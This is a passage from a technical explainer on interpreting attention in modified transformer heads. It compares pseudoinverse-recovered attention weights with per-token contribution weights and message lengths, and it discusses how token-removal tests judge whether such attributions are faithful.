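$$O'V^{+} - A_0V_0V_0^{+} = \underbrace{(AVV^{+} - A_0V_0V_0^{+})}_{\text{rest of the model}} + \underbrace{(O'-O)V^{+}}_{W_D\text{ in this head}} .$$

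The first part includes the new keys and values and any change in the inputs from earlier layers. The second is what $W_D$ adds in the head itself. The split still holds after summing the weights on the answer and averaging over heads, unless the rows are normalised first. For example, if $AVV^{+}$ put 0.17 on the answer, $W_D$ would account directly for only 0.02 of the increase from 0.06 to 0.19.

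| Comparison | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Softmax weight on the answer before and after training | Whether ordinary attention moved |
| $AVV^{+}$ in both models | Whether the recovered map changes without $W_D$ in the head |
| $O'V^{+}$ and $AVV^{+}$ within the DEX model | The direct effect of $W_D$ |
| Modified and unmodified heads, reported separately | Whether the increase is limited to heads with a $W_D$ |
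| DEX and the same training without $W_D$ | Whether $W_D$ is needed for the gain in accuracy |
| The DEX model with λ set to zero | Whether the trained model relies on $W_D$ |
| Reconstruction error and leverage for each head | Whether the fit is accurate and the answer's weight is recoverable |

The first three comparisons need only the two models and the same texts, with no further training. They would probably answer most of the question about the attention table. The softmax comparison is the easiest and avoids the pseudoinverse.

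Setting λ to zero everywhere is harder to interpret. The other matrices adapted to $W_D$ during training, so accuracy could fall below the original Llama's even if $W_D$ did nothing specific to retrieval. Removing $W_D$ also changes the inputs to every later layer. Training a second model without $W_D$ would be a fairer test of accuracy. That model should update the same key, value and output matrices at the same learning rate as DEX, because Kong's full fine-tuning used only a tenth of DEX's rate.

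The missing reconstruction error is probably the least serious omission, since in a long text it would mainly reveal mistakes in the code. *Exact Finite Attention Responses From RoPE Derivatives* (2026) reports this error for a different kind of effective weights, which have an exact formula. It checks all 14 heads in one layer of a small Qwen model on 16 texts, along with the heads' combined output. The mean squared error of the combined output is about $10^{-29}$ in double precision, and about $7\times10^{-14}$ against the model's own single-precision output. A similar check for DEX would take little effort, but leverages would better show whether the recovered weights mean anything.

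Kong and colleagues also trained three small models that would allow a stronger test: a standard transformer, a Differential Transformer, and the standard transformer with DEX added. The Differential Transformer computes its signed weights explicitly, so an analyst could apply the pseudoinverse to its head outputs, before the rescaling, and compare the recovered attention on the answer with the true figure. A mismatch would leave little reason to trust the DEX figures. However, these models may be too weak to find needles, since they average about 42 to 43 on the language benchmarks, compared with 60.2 for Llama-3.2-3B.

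### Reviews, code and later papers

Kong and colleagues published the paper in the main track of NeurIPS 2025. As of December 2026, no public review or released code seems to answer these questions, and no later paper seems to reuse the reconstruction. Replication looks feasible because the Llama weights are open and the training text comes from a public dataset. The paper gives the mixture of sources, the learning rate and the context length, but an outside team would still have to choose the normalisation and the pseudoinverse threshold.

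Later work gives some reason to doubt the broader idea that differential attention improves retrieval by cancelling noise. *Differential Transformer* reported a score of 85%, against 55% for a standard transformer, in 4,000-token texts with six needles and two questions. *LUCID* (2026), which proposes a competing attention design, found the reverse in texts of 2,048 tokens. Differential Transformer scored 72.4% with two needles, 35.4% with four and 26.0% with six, while standard attention scored 74.2%, 51.0% and 38.8%. *LUCID*'s models were trained on only about 6.5 billion tokens, compared with 350 billion in the original test, so the advantage may appear only with more training.

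The explanation is also disputed. *NDT* (2026) argues that several attention patterns help because they specialise in different aspects of a text, and combines them constructively instead of subtracting one from another. Kong's own analysis partly supports the noise-cancelling account. The two patterns in a differential head were very similar overall but differed more on the tokens with the highest weights, so the subtraction removes more of what they share. But this evidence comes from a model that subtracts one softmax pattern from another. DEX has only one softmax pattern, so the case that it cancels noise in the same way depends largely on the recovered weights.

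## Measuring each token's contribution without reconstructing weights

An analyst can find out what a gate or DEX did to a head without recovering any weights. They keep the softmax weights, pass each token's weighted value vector through the output change separately, and measure each result. This needs no pseudoinverse, so the left null space causes no ambiguity. However, it shows which tokens supplied the output, whereas effective attention shows which weights on the original values would imitate that output.

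### Sending each token through the change

A head's output is a sum of messages $a_{ij}v_j$, one from each token. Suppose the architecture multiplies token i's output by a matrix $M_i$. The multiplication can act on each message separately:

$$o'_i = \Bigl(\sum_j a_{ij}v_j\Bigr)M_i = \sum_j u_{ij}, \qquad u_{ij} = a_{ij}\,v_jM_i .$$

For DEX, $M_i$ is $I - W_D$ for every token. For a gate, it is a diagonal matrix of gate values, and for XSA it is the projection that removes the direction of $v_i$. If the architecture deletes the second channel, the three messages to the third token change from (0.5, 0), (0, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.2) to (0.5, 0), (0, 0) and (0.2, 0). The new messages add up to the modified output, (0.7, 0).

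Gates and XSA are not strictly linear, because $M_i$ depends on the text, so the analyst records $M_i$ and treats it as fixed. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for a whole transformer. It freezes the attention weights, the neuron activations and the scale factors of the normalisation layers, then passes each input token's part through the model separately. The parts add up exactly to the original hidden states. The feed-forward blocks need an extra rule that gates and projections don't, because each neuron computes a single number from all the parts together. DePass divides that number among the parts with a softmax, but other rules would also give parts that add up.

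Because $M_i$ is frozen, the method doesn't credit any token for setting the gate. But the method avoids several problems of reconstruction. Later tokens contribute no message in a causal model, and the method works on short texts. In the one-token text that had no exact attention weight, the token's changed message is the gated output, (1, 0).

### The length of a message

The simplest way to turn a message into a number is to measure its length. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi and colleagues proposed this *norm-based analysis* for ordinary heads, using value vectors after the output projection.

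In BERT, run on 992 Wikipedia passages, the more attention a head put on the separator token, the shorter the separator's value vector tended to be (rank correlation −0.69). The separator's messages were therefore short despite its large weights. Ordinary words showed almost no such relation (−0.06). Frequent words also had shorter value vectors, although they did not receive less attention. Message lengths differ from attention weights even in short texts, where null-space-free attention does not.

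Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the method on a task with known answers, matching German words to their English translations inside a translation model. For each English word, they picked the German word with the largest attention weight or the longest message. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with attention weights and 25.0% with message lengths, averaged over five training runs. Two dedicated alignment programs had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%.

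Length ignores direction, however. Two long messages that point in opposite directions cancel, but both look important.

### Adding direction

Cunningham and Cirone include direction in *Contribution Weights*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026. They project each message onto the head's output and divide by the output's squared length:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i,\ a_{ij}\tilde v_j\rangle}{\lVert o_i\rVert^2},$$

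where $\tilde v_j$ is the value vector after the output projection and $o_i$ is the sum of the messages. The contributions to each output sum to one because the messages sum to the output:

$$\sum_j c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i,\ \sum_j a_{ij}\tilde v_j\rangle}{\lVert o_i\rVert^2} = \frac{\langle o_i, o_i\rangle}{\lVert o_i\rVert^2} = 1 .$$

A negative contribution means that the message points against the output. Writing the inner product as two lengths and a cosine splits each contribution into attention, relative length and alignment:

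$$c_{ij} = a_{ij}\cdot\frac{\lVert\tilde v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\cdot\cos(o_i,\tilde v_j).$$

In the three-token example, we assume that the output projection leaves lengths and angles unchanged. Before any change to the output, the third token contributes 0.2 × 1.64 × 0.99 = 0.32 and the second contributes 0.3 × 1.16 × 0.58 = 0.20. The third token gets less attention than the second but contributes more, because its value vector is longer and points in almost the same direction as the output.

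Cunningham and Cirone measured how well these factors predict contributions in Llama-3.1-8B. For tokens after the first, attention weights alone explained 45% of the variance. Multiplying them by relative length raised this to 58%, and multiplying them by alignment instead raised it to 83%. They conclude that direction matters more than length. With the first token included, though, the order is reversed, at 49% with length and 31% with alignment. The first token is usually an attention sink with a short value vector, so its length matters a great deal. On average it received 71% of the attention but supplied only 14% of the output. (The paper prints identical figures for the 3-billion-parameter Llama, which looks like a copying error.)

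The measure above describes a single head. A second version projects each message onto the output of the whole layer, so that the contributions of all heads together sum to one.

### Contributions to a modified output

Cunningham and Cirone define contribution weights for ordinary heads. The extension to modified outputs is a derivation from their formula and not a result of their paper. It replaces each message with its changed version and the output with $o'_i$:

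$$c'_{ij} = \frac{\langle o'_i,\ u_{ij}\rangle}{\lVert o'_i\rVert^2}.$$

These also sum to one, by the same argument. With the second channel deleted, the squared length of the output is 0.49, so the first token contributes 0.7 × 0.5/0.49 = 0.714, the second contributes 0, and the third contributes 0.7 × 0.2/0.49 = 0.286.

| Change to the third token's output | Message lengths | Contributions | Weights from the pseudoinverse |
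|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.5, 0.3, 0.283) | (0.473, 0.203, 0.324) | (0.3, 0.1, 0.4) |
| One gate of 0.5 | (0.25, 0.15, 0.141) | (0.473, 0.203, 0.324) | (0.15, 0.05, 0.2) |
| XSA | (0.354, 0.212, 0) | (2.5, −1.5, 0) | (0.1, −0.1, 0) |
| Second channel deleted | (0.5, 0, 0.2) | (0.714, 0, 0.286) | (0.467, −0.233, 0.233) |
| DEX | (0.559, 0.3, 0.224) | (0.610, 0.088, 0.302) | (0.417, −0.133, 0.283) |

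The extension is hardly needed for DEX. Once $W_D$ is merged into the output projection, the original formula applies directly and gives the same contributions, although merging changes the effective attention.

As the gate row shows, contributions within a head don't detect a gate that almost closes the head, because they always sum to one. The message lengths do detect it, and so does the version that compares all heads in a layer, since a gated head supplies less of the layer's output.

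XSA is the worst case because it shrinks the output's length from 0.86 to 0.14, and the two remaining messages, (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.15, 0.15), mostly cancel. Dividing by such a short output gives contributions of 2.5 and −1.5. These can grow without limit as the output approaches zero, so an average over many positions could mainly reflect the ones where the head outputs almost nothing. For the first token of a causal XSA model, the output is exactly zero and the contributions are undefined. Dividing by the whole layer's output instead would usually help.

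The third token's own contribution is zero because XSA removes everything along $v_3$, so none of its message gets through. But $v_3$ also sets the direction that XSA removes from the other messages, and the contributions don't include this effect because they are computed with the projection frozen. In Zhai's code, a value vector of zero switches the projection off, so setting $v_3$ to zero would change the output from (0.1, −0.1) to (0.5, 0.3).

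Contribution weights can miss tokens in ordinary heads too. Suppose three tokens have values (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and attention weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The output is (1, 0), and the contributions are 1, 0 and 0. The second and third messages are perpendicular to the output and cancel each other, but removing either one would change the output. The message lengths are 1, 0.25 and 0.25, which are nonzero for all three tokens, so it seems sensible to report both measures.

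### Supplying an output and imitating it

The two approaches use similar arithmetic. A pseudoinverse weight is the inner product of a token's value vector with a rescaled output, while a contribution is the inner product of the token's *changed* value vector with the output, multiplied by the token's softmax weight. Most of the practical differences between the approaches come from the softmax weight.

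For instance, if the first and third tokens both had the value (1, 0), the pseudoinverse would give them equal weights of 0.35, but their contributions would be 0.60 and 0.24, in the same 5:2 ratio as their attention weights. In the earlier example where the pseudoinverse assigned 99% of the output to one token because its value vector was longer, the contributions are 53% and 47%.

In long texts, pseudoinverse maps are diffuse, while contributions are more concentrated than attention. Cunningham and Cirone measure this with entropy, which is higher when weights are more widely spread. In the larger Llama model, with the first token left out, they report an average entropy of 2.61 for attention weights and 2.27 for the absolute contributions.

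With the second channel deleted, the second token has a recovered weight of −0.233 but contributes zero to the output. The deletion removed the token's entire message, so the negative weight comes from the least-squares rule and does not show that the head suppressed the token. Similarly, in the DEX row, the second token still adds to the output, though its share falls from 0.203 to 0.088.

Contributions are also an imperfect record of change, because a token's contribution can change even when its message does not. The deletion leaves the first token's message at (0.5, 0), but its contribution rises from 0.473 to 0.714 because the rest of the output has changed. Recovered weights are better for showing how a head would have to reweight its existing values, and exact ones show a gate's full effect.

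For most other purposes, contributions and message lengths seem better. In the DEX retrieval test, an analyst could add up the contributions of the answer, the seven other needles and the filler, with and without $W_D$ in the same trained head. This would avoid the problems with leverage and with normalising signed weights. It would also take little computation, about as much for a whole map as for the attention scores.

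### Removing a token inside the head

We can use either kind of map to predict how the output changes if we set one token's value vector $v_j$ to zero and keep the attention weights and $M_i$ fixed. The real output loses the message $u_{ij}$. If the recovered weights described the head's actual mixture, the output would lose $x_{ij}v_j$ instead.

With the second channel deleted, removing the second token leaves the output at (0.7, 0). The pseudoinverse row predicts (0.7, 0.233), which is impossible because the second channel no longer exists.

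Even exact weights can mispredict the effect of removing a token. Using the exact XSA row, (0.5, 0.3, −0.4), we would predict that removing the first token changes the output from (0.1, −0.1) to (−0.4, −0.1), but the actual result is (−0.15, 0.15). Part of the diagonal weight of −0.4 cancelled the first token's message, so without that message the weight becomes −0.15. A gate with one value per head avoids this problem because its exact weights don't depend on the other tokens' values.

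The changed messages always pass this test because they follow from the same linear algebra. A more informative test is whether the tokens with large contributions affect the model's predictions.

### Removing tokens from the whole model

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes the two scores that researchers usually use to test a map of token contributions. *Comprehensiveness* is the damage to the model's prediction when the tokens the map ranks highest are removed, and *sufficiency* is the damage when only those tokens are kept. A good map has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency scores.

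Cunningham and Cirone ran both tests on Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. They used maths word problems from GSM8K and educational web pages from FineWeb-Edu, with up to 512 tokens per text. The procedure was as follows:

1. In every head, average each token's score over its own position and all later ones.
2. In each layer, set the projected value vectors with the highest or lowest scores to zero.
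3. Let the changes carry through to later layers, and measure how much worse the model predicts the text.

The paper compares absolute contributions with three other measures: attention weights, attention times the length of the value vector, and that product divided by the length of the layer's output. On GSM8K, absolute contributions did best for every model and removal rate, and attention weights generally did worst. The ranking was much the same on FineWeb-Edu. Llama-3.1-8B also kept its accuracy on question-answering and reasoning tests at higher removal rates when tokens were chosen by contribution. The paper shows these results only as curves, so the size of the advantage is hard to state.

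The third rival method did slightly better than the second, which Cunningham and Cirone take as a sign that each head's influence on the layer matters. But the third method divides by the same number for every head at a given position, so it can only change how much each position counts in the average.

The main experiment protected sink tokens, identified by a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the start-of-text token, from removal. This protection helped the competing measures. In a separate run without it, removing the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse at once, while removing tokens by contribution damaged them gradually. Removing the *lowest*-ranked tokens also damaged Qwen3-8B early, because it relies on several sinks and most measures ranked some of them low. A token that contributes little to the output can therefore still be necessary for the model to work.

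### How far to trust removal tests

Cunningham and Cirone did not compare their rankings with random removal. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) show why this matters. They tested explanations of seven language models by keeping the top-ranked 20% of tokens and deleting the rest. In 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and explanation method, the chosen tokens preserved the prediction better than a random set of the same size less than half the time. By their figures, only 4 of the 18 involved attention weights, and the rest involved gradients. The contribution experiments show which measure is best, but not how much better it is than chance.

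The method of removing tokens also matters. In one of Basu and Chakraborty's examples, attention selects "gorgeous" and "seductive" from a positive film review. Deleting the other words preserves 79% of the model's signal, but replacing them with words from other reviews preserves only 39%. On a logical inference test with a Llama 3.2 model, the tokens selected by attention beat random ones 86% of the time with deletion and 43% with replacement.

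A third method, Value Zeroing, sets one token's value vector to zero and measures how much another token's representation changes by the end of the layer. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) proposes this instead of removing the word from the input, which would also change the queries and keys, and so the attention pattern under study. In a BERT model fine-tuned for grammatical agreement, Value Zeroing scores had a rank correlation of 0.31 with the effect of blanking out the word itself, compared with 0.14 for message lengths and −0.07 for attention weights. This was the highest correlation of the methods tested, but it is still low. A map that predicts the effect of zeroing value vectors may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of the words themselves.

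*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an explanation as faithful only for a particular set of interventions, and the model must have been trained on inputs altered in the same way. Ordinary language models are never trained with zeroed value vectors, so some of the damage in these tests may come from unfamiliar inputs rather than lost information.

The two scores can also disagree. Hong and colleagues found that removing DePass's top-ranked tokens hurt Llama-2-13B more than removing those chosen by other methods. When they kept only the top-ranked tokens, the methods performed about equally, with attention slightly ahead. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) reports a similar split for a gradient-based method on a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Redundancy also complicates these scores, as Kadem and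 Zheng point out for model components. If two tokens carry the same information, removing either one alone has little effect, but removing both may have a large one.

An experiment that alters the attention output without removing any tokens shows that direction matters beyond a single head. He et al. split what each token receives from other tokens into a part parallel to its own value vector and a part perpendicular to it. In Qwen3-1.7B, shrinking the parallel part, even to zero, changed perplexity by less than one point, while removing the perpendicular part raised it by tens of thousands. Two contributions of equal length may therefore affect later layers very differently. Contribution weights account for direction relative to the output rather than to the token's own value vector, so this experiment does not test them directly.

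The most useful test for a modified head would be to rank the same tokens by contribution and by recovered weight, then remove the tokens selected by each ranking and, as a control, an equal number of random tokens. Neither Kong and colleagues nor Cunningham and Cirone report such a test. It would need at least two removal methods, each run with sinks protected and unprotected, because the published results change with both choices.
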